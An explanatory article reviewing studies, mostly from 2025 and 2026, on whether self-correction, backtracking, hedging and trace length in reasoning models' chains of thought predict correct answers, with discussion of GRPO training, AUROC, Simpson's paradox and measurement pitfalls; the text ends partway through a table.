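# Whether self-correction and backtracking in reasoning traces predict correct answers

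## Reasoning traces and what it means to predict correctness

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). In it, the model often drops one approach for another, expresses doubt about an earlier step, repeats a calculation that was already correct, or argues against its own conclusion. On another attempt at the same question, the same model may go straight to the answer.

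A trace that backtracks or corrects itself may be more likely to end in a correct answer, since careful people revise their work, or less likely, since people who are lost also revise. Since 2025, researchers have tested both possibilities on large collections of traces whose final answers a program can mark right or wrong. The results matter to anyone who cannot check an answer directly and uses the trace to decide whether to trust it. They also matter to developers, who can sample many traces for one question and want to know which to keep.

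### Training on answers alone

Prompting a language model to work step by step improved its answers well before reasoning models existed. In reasoning models, training also shapes those steps, mostly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* introduced it in January 2025, and the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September.

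DeepSeek trained a base model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, and the training algorithm compared them by giving each an "advantage", A = (r − m) / s, where r is the output's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 have the right answer. The 4 correct outputs then get an advantage of about +1.7, and the 12 wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes everything in a correct output more likely, so if a correct trace contains two false starts and a pointless recheck, training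 reinforces those passages as much as the step that solved the problem. This kind of training can therefore favour backtracking that works, but it can also reinforce backtracking that appeared in a correct output without contributing to the answer.

Average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Responses also grew steadily longer, though reinforcement learning can lengthen wrong answers too. The DeepSeek team counted ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

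A single trace caught the public's attention. An intermediate version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, expanded the result, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the beginning. Guo and colleagues call this an aha moment for the researchers too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the model, lists reflection among the "sophisticated reasoning behaviors" that emerged without instruction. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, a 2025 comparison of the two systems, credits self-reflection and verification loops with refining outputs into a "more robust final answer". Such descriptions make it easy to treat every "wait" as a sign of good reasoning.

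The evidence for that step was weak. The printed excerpt ends before any final answer, and its second attempt starts with the same squaring step as the abandoned one. The count of reflective words rose as responses got longer, so some of the increase comes from having more text. The timing of "wait" also has another possible explanation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point.

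A model can improve and write "wait" more often even if its traces that contain "wait" are no more accurate than its others. Testing whether such a feature predicts correctness requires comparing traces with and without it from the same model. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made this comparison for more than a million traces from small models. They found that changes of approach were rare and that traces containing them were less accurate than the rest.

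### The parts of a trace

A model might be asked, for example, how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. A short trace might run as follows.

| Text of the trace | What it contains |
|---|---|
| There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100, and 20 multiples of 5. | An ordinary step, with an error |
| Wait, 100 is not below 100, so there are only 19 multiples of 5. | A backtrack |
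| Six numbers are multiples of 15, so I might need 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. | A hedge ("might") and a candidate answer |
| But the question excludes numbers divisible by both, and 46 still counts those six once. | An objection |
| So I subtract 12 instead, which gives 40. | A backtrack and a new candidate answer |
| Let me verify: 27 multiples of 3 only and 13 multiples of 5 only make 40. | A check |

A backtrack is any point where the trace retracts or abandons an earlier step, approach or answer, whether or not the change helps. A self-correction is a backtrack that replaces an error with something right. Both backtracks in the table are self-corrections. If the trace had continued with "Alternatively, 'or' usually includes both, so the answer is 46," that would have been a backtrack but not a self-correction, because it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

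In a check, the model re-examines earlier work and may leave it unchanged. In an objection, it gives a reason against its current line of reasoning, and can then answer that reason, ignore it or act on it. A hedge only weakens a claim. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but" often open these passages, and researchers call them reflection tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how that model reasons, found that it often uses "wait" or "alternatively" when it reconsiders.

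If a backtrack counts as self-correction only when it succeeds, self-correction will correlate with correct answers by definition, leaving nothing to test. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, call a reflection "effective" when it leads to the right answer, and report that about 67.8% of reflections in their collection were useless. They had filtered the collection toward responses likely to contain errors, which raises that share. Their label can describe how often reflection succeeds, but it can't be used to predict correctness, because applying it requires knowing whether the answer is right. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro define a "reasoning shift" without reference to success, but their formal "Aha!" moment requires, among other things, that traces with a shift do better than the model's traces on that problem as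 a whole, so only the shift can be tested as a predictor.

### Lift, AUROC and the question held fixed

The simplest measure of how well a feature predicts correctness is its lift, which is the accuracy of traces with the feature minus the accuracy of traces without it. Lift is easy to read, but it is also easy to get badly wrong. For example, suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each.

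| | Traces that backtrack | Traces that do not | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 19 of 20 correct (95%) | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | +5 points |
| Hard question | 32 of 80 correct (40%) | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | +10 points |
| Both pooled | 51 of 100 correct (51%) | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | −27 points |

Traces that backtrack do better on each question but far worse when the questions are pooled. This happens because 80 of the 100 traces that backtrack come from the hard question, compared with only 20 of those that do not, so the pooled comparison is mostly between a hard question and an easy one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

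AUROC, the other common measure, suits features that come in degrees, such as length or the number of hedges. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong traces tend to score higher. In the example, if traces with a backtrack score 1 and the rest score 0, the AUROC is 0.35 for the pooled traces, 0.55 for the easy question alone, and 0.53 for the hard one.

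The hard question thus has twice the lift but a slightly lower AUROC. Even with a lift of 10 points, using backtracking to sort right traces from wrong ones on that question would work little better than chance, because 48 of the 62 wrong traces also backtrack.

A within-question comparison avoids the pooling problem by comparing several traces from one model on the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question for each of ten models. They subtracted the question's average feature value from each trace's value, did the same with correctness, and correlated the differences. In the invented example, this changes the correlation from −0.28 when pooled to +0.08. They warn against raw correlations because, as in the example, harder questions may call for longer traces and more review while also having lower accuracy.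 They also analyze each model separately because models differ in style, and a wordy model can be a strong one.

Results from real data also change when the question is held fixed, though less dramatically. On mathematics problems, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces from their smallest model with a change of approach were 18 points less accurate than those without one. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) reduced the gap to about 8 points. More than half of the raw gap therefore reflected the problems and temperatures at which changes of approach occurred, rather than differences between traces on the same problem at the same temperature.

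Within-question comparison can't use questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so Feng and colleagues dropped them. Their results therefore come only from questions of intermediate difficulty for each model. The team also sampled most models at four different temperatures, so two traces on the same question could differ because of temperature as well as chance.

Holding the question fixed also doesn't establish causation. An early mistake in a trace both lowers the chance of a correct answer and prompts backtracking, so backtracking can be associated with wrong answers even if it helps every time it occurs. Only experiments that change the trace can show whether a feature causes correct answers rather than just predicting them.

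### Three measurement traps

Every test stops the model at some maximum number of tokens. A trace that hits the limit has usually given no final answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Backtracking uses tokens, so traces that backtrack will tend to hit the limit more often, which lowers their measured accuracy regardless of how good the reasoning is. The effect is larger when the limit is tight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics prompt includes a hard cap of 750 output tokens, whereas the long traces that He and colleagues collected averaged 4,418.

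That study's results suggest that something like this went wrong. Under matched prompting, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in 54% of its traces without a change of approach on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. DeepSeek itself reports 97.3% on the same set. Truncation is the likely cause, though strict answer matching could account for part of the gap. Excluding unfinished traces only partly solves the problem, because the model was often struggling in the traces that reached the length limit.

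Keyword counts are easy to compute, but they are also unreliable because they miss meaning. DeepSeek's list of reflective words includes "but", and most uses of "but" in English don't retract anything. "Wait" can introduce a change of method or a recheck of a sum that was already correct. A model can also drop an approach without saying so.

The more careful studies use keywords only as a first pass. Feng and colleagues split traces at a list of phrases, then had a language model label each piece as progress or review, using the five pieces on either side as context. They compared its labels with their own on 30 traces. The model found about 84% of the text they had marked as review, and rarely mistook progress for review. Their "review" label covers rereading, restating and checking as well as retracting, so a result about review may not hold for backtracking alone.

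d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro demanded both a cue word and a substantive revision of the plan. Their human annotators read 100 responses without cue words and found no changes of approach among them, which suggests that the cue requirement loses little for the model they checked. More troubling is how far the annotators differed from one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of humans averaged 0.42 on 20 examples. The automated judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.79 against the humans' majority vote. People do not fully agree on what a change of approach is, and no detector can be much sharper than the concept behind it.

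The last problem is hindsight bias. A judge who knows whether the final answer is correct can easily see a reversal as floundering if the answer is wrong and as wise if it is right. The label then reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators assessed the final answer before they labelled the sections of the trace, which suits a study of where errors lie but makes the labels poor evidence about prediction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro withheld all signs of correctness from their human annotators, and Feng and colleagues gave their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no answers.

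Withholding the answer does not fully solve this problem, because a capable judge can work out the answer itself. Feng and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that Claude sometimes labelled every step of a trace as successful even when it could tell that the final answer was wrong.

### Which models the evidence covers

Researchers can count backtracks only if they can see the trace, so they have mostly studied models whose traces are available. Eight of the ten models that Feng and colleagues studied are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them: DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models derived from it, three from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Traces were also available for the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro worked mainly with Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which were small even for 2025.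 The best of these solved about two-thirds of the MATH-500 problems after training.

Most leading models of December 2026 do not expose their raw reasoning traces. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, but its developer documentation offers only a summary of the reasoning, not the raw tokens. Anthropic describes the visible thinking text of its Claude models as a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and its *migration guide* repeats this for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries unless users arranged otherwise, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. *what is reasoning*, a post of August 2026, points out that gpt-oss outputs its reasoning as ordinary, readable text before the answer.

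Summaries of reasoning traces can't replace the traces themselves. Another model may have written the summary, and it can leave out false starts and hedges, so a count of backtracks in a summary partly measures how the summariser writes. Outsiders mostly have to infer from weaker models how the strongest current models backtrack and whether their backtracking predicts anything.

The tasks are narrow as well. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with short answers, because a program can grade thousands of them. Feng and colleagues add 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro add cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, but leave open whether their results carry over to open-ended reasoning or conversations of several turns. Legal arguments and medical judgments often can't be checked against a single correct answer,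 so readers would have even more reason to look to the trace for help.

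## Trace length

Length is the easiest feature of a trace to measure. Counting tokens requires no keyword list or judge, so it mostly avoids the problems of detection and hindsight that affect the other features. Length also complicates the interpretation of those features, because each backtrack, check or hedge makes a trace longer. If long traces tend to be wrong, a count of backtracks will predict wrong answers even if backtracking itself doesn't cause errors.

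### Across questions

On a mixed set of questions, wrong answers have longer traces than right ones. In *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the median wrong trace is 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths of right and wrong traces overlap heavily, so length is a better guide to the accuracy of a batch of answers than to whether any one answer is right. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, the larger problem set from which MATH-500 comes, both models averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens when right and more than 6,000 when wrong.

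*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale et al., 2025) tested length as a predictor on ten sets of questions, mostly trivia, medicine and general exam material, ranking shorter traces as more likely to be right. Four reasoning models of 32 billion parameters had average AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.76, depending on the model and the prompt. Results varied more by subject. One of the models, OpenThinker2, reached 0.85 on trivia questions but only 0.60 on SuperGPQA, a hard exam covering many disciplines.

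Devic and colleagues found that models' stated confidence predicted correct answers about as well as token count did, and that the two signals partly complemented each other. When they put both on a common scale and added them, the sum predicted correctness better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. But they took only one trace per question, so a long trace in their data may only indicate that the question was hard.

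### Several traces on the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) removed that problem by generating 20 traces for each question and comparing the shortest, the longest and a random one. The questions were 90 competition mathematics problems and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

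| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

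The longest trace is a bad choice in every case, but the evidence for choosing the shortest is weaker. On mathematics, the shortest trace is more accurate than a random one by 2 to 16 percentage points, but QwQ-32B's 2.2-point advantage amounts to two problems out of 90. On the science questions, the shortest trace is barely better than a random one, and for DeepSeek-R1 it is slightly worse. An unusually long trace is therefore stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an unusually short trace is of a correct one.

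In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses before training models with a reward for brevity. They generated ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. Wrong responses were longer than right responses to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for a 7-billion-parameter model, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

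A few very long traces can raise an average like this. Yi and colleagues, who limited responses to 16,000 tokens, show part of one that degenerates into repeated "Wait"s. But Hassid and colleagues found gaps of about the same size after excluding unfinished traces. On the middle third of their mathematics problems by difficulty for each model, wrong traces were about 5,600 to 6,800 tokens longer than correct ones.

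The shortest trace is not always the most accurate. Su and colleagues ranked ten traces per question by length and computed the accuracy at each rank. One model did best with its second-shortest trace on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The other did best with its shortest on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Very short traces sometimes leave out steps that the problem needs.

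### Voting among the first to finish

Hassid and colleagues used their finding to design a method for choosing answers, which they call short-m@k. It starts k traces on the same question in parallel, stops the rest as soon as m of them finish, and takes the most common answer among those m. If there is a tie, it takes the answer from the shortest of the tied traces.

With m set to 1, the method takes the first answer produced. For the Nemotron model, it reached 57% accuracy on the mathematics problems with about 60% of the tokens that ordinary majority voting used to reach the same accuracy. But on the other three models, majority voting was more accurate once there were enough traces.

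Letting three traces finish (short-3@k) worked better. On mathematics, it beat majority voting at every token budget, by about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens per question and about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000. It also took up to a third less time. Extra traces delay an ordinary vote, which has to wait for the slowest one, but they speed up short-m@k by making an early finish more likely.

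The gain seems to depend on discarding the long traces. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept all eight traces in the vote and tried weighting each by signals that included its length. No weighting improved significantly on a plain majority vote, and the weighted votes nearly always gave the same answer as the plain one.

### Code tasks where more steps go with success

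Programming is a partial exception. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) prompted six reasoning models to reason in numbered steps on 100 programming tasks. For one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, success on the hard tasks rose with the number of steps, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The number of steps mattered less on ordinary tasks.

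This is weak evidence against the general pattern. The sample held only 14 hard tasks, and Xue and colleagues singled out the 0.79 figure from six models. The comparison is also across tasks, and it counts steps that the prompt asked for, about eight per task for this model, whereas the mathematics studies count thousands of tokens of free-running reasoning. A second result is more informative because it comes from changing the number of steps. When the team cut the steps by 10 to 30%, models often still solved ordinary tasks but did significantly worse on hard ones, so some of the length on hard tasks is necessary.

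### The dispute over reasoning training

Devic and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes trace length predictive of correctness. They compared their reasoning models with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family. The average AUROC for length was 0.57 to 0.63 for the chat model and 0.65 to 0.76 for the reasoning models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was 0.59 for the chat model and 0.74 to 0.81 for the reasoning models under the same prompt.

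Althoubi disputes this. He tested eight models on MATH-500, four with a reasoning trace and four without, and found that length predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929. The two groups' averages were almost identical, at 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma 3 27B, which he says had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC. He had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and he reports that the prediction failed.

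Two of his four models without reasoning are weaker evidence than the other two because they are Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off. They have the same weights, and so the same training, as two of the reasoning models. Switching the mode on raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.030 for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. The case against Devic and colleagues therefore depends on the two Gemma models, which scored 0.893 and 0.929. If the description of their training is right, these two models are enough to show that a strong length signal can exist without reasoning training.

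Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. In his data, length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. He points out that Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where response length varies little.

The multiple-choice format limits how well any signal can predict correct answers. Qwen3-8B got 63% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond right. If a model with that score either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows about half the answers, and about a fifth of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in its output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so by Althoubi's calculation no signal can exceed an AUROC of about 0.90.

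But format can't be the whole explanation. Devic and colleagues gave the chat model and the reasoning models the same questions, so the format was the same before and after training. Length also predicted correctness especially well on TriviaQA, which asks for short free-form answers. Under one prompt, the AUROC was 0.61 for the chat model and 0.75 to 0.85 for the reasoning models. Both findings can hold if length becomes informative once a model writes more on some questions than on others. Any model has to write out a calculation for a competition problem, but a trivia question may draw a long response only from a model trained to reason.

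### Whether length carries over to other benchmarks

Trace length predicted correctness less well when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, two of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. For six of them, it fell more than the AUROC of any of the other three signals he compared, which included agreement among traces.

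Part of this drop comes from how he measured it. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses limit how well length can predict correctness. He also pooled the four benchmarks, whose typical trace lengths differ. Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME problems and about 9,500 on GPQA Diamond, so the trace for a right answer on AIME will often be longer than the trace for a wrong one on GPQA. Within a single benchmark, length could still predict correctness very well. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, came from AMC, another American mathematics competition among the four benchmarks.

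A user who sets a length cut-off on one kind of question and applies it to another will still have this problem. Changing the model causes a similar problem. Across the same five benchmarks, Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged about 9,400 tokens per problem and Qwen3-32B about 5,600, so a trace that is long for Qwen3-32B may be ordinary for Olmo-3-Think-7B. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different way to detect doubt in a trace, gives inconsistency across models as a reason not to rely on length.

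### Why wrong traces run long

Question difficulty explains part of the link between trace length and correctness. When Hassid and colleagues split their mathematics problems into thirds by success rate, models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third as on the easiest. Difficulty can't explain why right and wrong traces on the same question differ in length, but it does affect how much they differ. On the hardest third of the science questions, right traces were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models. Devic and colleagues likewise found that length lost predictive power on questions where accuracy was low.

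Length is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. Su and colleagues compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the distilled model it was trained from. DeepScaleR used more tokens on harder problems when they were within its reach. Among the MATH problems it always solved, it averaged 1,691 tokens on those the distilled model also always solved and 2,833 on those the distilled model did not.

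This adjustment failed on the hardest problems. Both models wrote less on average on problems that neither ever solved (5,846 and 6,500 tokens) than on problems that only DeepScaleR sometimes solved (6,646 and 7,387). Su and colleagues call this underthinking and suggest that the models either did not detect the extra difficulty or lacked the knowledge to respond to it. Their limit of about 8,000 tokens complicates the comparison. The averages are so close to the limit that many traces were probably cut off, so their full lengths are unknown.

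Among traces on the same question, extra length could cause errors or result from them. Su and colleagues conjecture that once a trace contains the right answer, further text mostly adds chances to spoil it. But the model could just as plausibly make an early error and then keep writing as it tries to resolve the contradictions. Length alone can't show which explanation is right. Hassid and colleagues found that correct traces usually contain fewer backtracks even among traces of similar length, which suggests that the content of the extra text matters too.

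Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to particular words. At each point in a trace, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities, and is high when many continuations are about equally likely. The team looked for "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", which tend to appear where entropy is high. The idea is that an uncertain model produces more of these tokens and explores more of the paths that follow them, which makes the trace longer.

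The number of times the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in a trace had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with trace length, and it predicted correctness about as well as length did. For OpenThinker2, the average AUROC was 0.738 for the count and 0.728 for length. Even counting "maybe" alone gave an AUROC of 0.814 on trivia questions.

Like DeepSeek's count of reflective words, however, this count might only be a proxy for length. Althoubi tested this with a count of hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after he removed the part that length could explain. That is a good reason not to treat the count as evidence separate from length, but it doesn't refute the proposed mechanism. If forks make traces long, removing the effect of length also removes the effect of the forks.

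Truncation could also mimic an effect of reasoning training, because reasoning models hit token limits more often than chat models do. Devic and colleagues cut traces off at 4,096 tokens in their main tests, and in Althoubi's tests Qwen3-8B averaged more than that even on multiple-choice exam questions. But other runs by Devic and colleagues suggest that truncation explains little. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average score for trace length was still 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1, another reasoning model, compared with 0.595 for the chat model.

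Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, and fewer than 1% of traces on MATH-500 reached that limit. Wrong answers were also rare, so traces that reached the limit could make up about an eighth of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. Dropping them would lower the model's AUROC only from 0.87 to about 0.85. On AIME, 9% of the same model's traces reached the limit, and they could make up a third of its wrong answers. An AUROC from that benchmark is therefore more suspect.

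The last candidate is a bias in the training algorithm. The group-based advantage A that DeepSeek used comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use. In its standard form, GRPO divides A by the response's length, so each token in a response of t tokens carries a weight of A/t. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.6, each token carries a penalty of 0.0006 when the response has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00006 when it has 10,000. The total penalty is the same, but training discourages each token of the long response less. Among right responses, training encourages each token of a short one more. According to Devic and colleagues, Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by length.

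If GRPO's bias created the length signal, Dr. GRPO, the variant without that bias, should remove it. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each algorithm. The average AUROC for length across their ten sets of questions was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO, so the signal grew slightly even without the bias.

The result also weakens the paper's larger claim a little, because a gain of about 0.03 is far smaller than the differences between its 32-billion-parameter models and the chat model. Training lasted only about 200 steps, and longer training might have done more. But three of the four larger models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, without reinforcement learning. The fourth, Skywork-OR1, started from a model trained this way and added reinforcement learning without the length division. All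 four could have picked up the tendency to write longer traces when wrong from DeepSeek-R1, whatever caused it there.

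## Backtracking and accuracy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces that backtrack are less often correct, at least in small models. This might be expected, since backtracks make traces longer and long traces are more often wrong. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found the opposite for models with more reasoning training. Among traces on the same question, those in which the model revised an earlier statement were right much more often. Both teams used problems from MATH-500, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

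### A million traces from small models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained three models with GRPO and collected traces at regular points during training. Changes of approach occurred in 6.31% of all traces. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced most of the data, and its traces were right 2.57% of the time with a change of approach and 16.44% of the time without one.

That comparison pools mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid.

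| Task | Traces | Share with a change of approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model almost never solved Rush Hour puzzles, and it changed approach on them far more often than on other tasks. Rush Hour makes up 83% of the traces with a change of approach but only 41% of those without one. Even if traces with a change had been as accurate as the rest on the same task, their pooled accuracy would have been only about 5%. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 points in the overall accuracy gap.

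The remaining 3 points are an average of opposite results in mathematics and crosswords. In mathematics, traces with a change of approach did worse, though only by 8.3 points with the problem and temperature held fixed. In crosswords, they did 10.5 points better, but the same controls cut that advantage to 3.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second estimate of the mathematics gap, at a single temperature and with the training stage held fixed, is 6.2 points. The two larger models, which were given only mathematics problems, had gaps of 8.3 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 5.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B) with the problem held fixed.

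Some of the smallest model's figures are hard to reconcile with these. With the problem held fixed, the paper's appendix gives mathematics gaps of only 0.3 to 1.1 points at the three lower temperatures. An estimate that pools all four temperatures should fall roughly within the range of the four separate estimates, but the pooled figure of 8.3 points is larger than any of them. The gap is in the same direction every time, so only its size is in doubt.

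A change of approach was a worse sign when the model's predictions were otherwise confident. The raw accuracy gap was 7.4 points in the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest average entropy, compared with 22.9 points in the rest. With the problem held fixed, the gap among the high-entropy traces was no longer statistically significant.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a way for models to correct themselves. For the models they trained, the data fit that description, although prompting the smallest one to reconsider in a second attempt did raise its mathematics accuracy. These models were barely reasoning models, however. Training raised the smallest one's accuracy on MATH-500 from 31% to only 35%, and its 750-token limit left little room to finish a second approach.

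### Two rates for DeepSeek-R1

To see whether the result held for stronger models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They give two incompatible figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 changed approach on MATH-500. In the main text, they report a rate between 0.00% and 0.25%, depending on temperature, and warn that so few cases make the accuracy estimates unstable. In the results tables, the rate is about 5%.

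The higher rate is more credible because the detailed table lists 188 to 207 cases among the 4,000 traces at each temperature, and the appendix discusses matching percentages. The main text's range for GPT-4o doesn't match the table either, so both of the main text's ranges may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

The higher rate gives 997 cases, enough to compare accuracy, instead of a few dozen at most. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 17% to 25% of the traces with a change of approach and in 53% to 56% of those without one. This raw gap of more than 30 points does not control for differences between problems, and truncated traces probably lower both accuracy rates.

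Even 5% is low for a model known for writing "wait". The detector read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace (roughly 1,000 tokens), so it missed any later change of approach. It also counted doubtful cases as no change, and its judge's instructions included the phrase "these events are rare". Many of the DeepSeek-R1 traces counted as having no change of approach may therefore contain one later. The 30-point gap is better read as a comparison between traces with a visible early change of approach and all the others.

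### Counting backtracks

Hassid and colleagues counted how many times each trace backtracked and found fewer backtracks in correct traces, even at similar lengths. The shorter, more accurate traces also had longer backtracks on average. This may be because the model followed an alternative through in those traces but kept switching after a few lines in the wrong ones.

Their main models have 32 to 670 billion parameters and write traces of 11,000 to 19,000 tokens on competition mathematics. A negative association between backtracking and accuracy is therefore not confined to small models with tight token limits. But a count of backtracks measures something different from a yes-or-no label, which treats a trace with two backtracks the same as a trace with twenty.

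### Revision in models trained to reason

Nyandwi and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, mostly in matched pairs from the same family. They tested 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight text-only and seven that also handle images. The models answered questions from six benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, visual puzzles and exam subjects. GPT-4o labelled each of the 15,282 traces for nine behaviours and a list of reasoning failures.

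One of the nine behaviours is "self-correction", which the team defined as explicitly revising or correcting an earlier statement. The revision doesn't have to fix an error, so the label is closer to backtracking in general. It also covers small repairs such as a corrected sum, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told their human annotators to ignore. A model can keep the rest of its work after repairing a sum, but a change of method usually means that the first method failed.

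Reasoning models revised their statements in 21% to 55% of traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. They were also much more likely to test hypotheses by considering several possibilities, and to acknowledge uncertainty, which corresponds roughly to hedging. The difference in revision appears before reinforcement learning. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had so far been trained only to imitate examples revised their statements in 34.5% of traces when the examples contained long reasoning and in 1.0% when they did not.

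The table shows each behaviour's lift in percentage points. The last two columns come from a within-question comparison, in which two versions of Qwen3-4B each answered 250 MATH-500 problems eight times.

| Behaviour | All text models | All image models | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a statement | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
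| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

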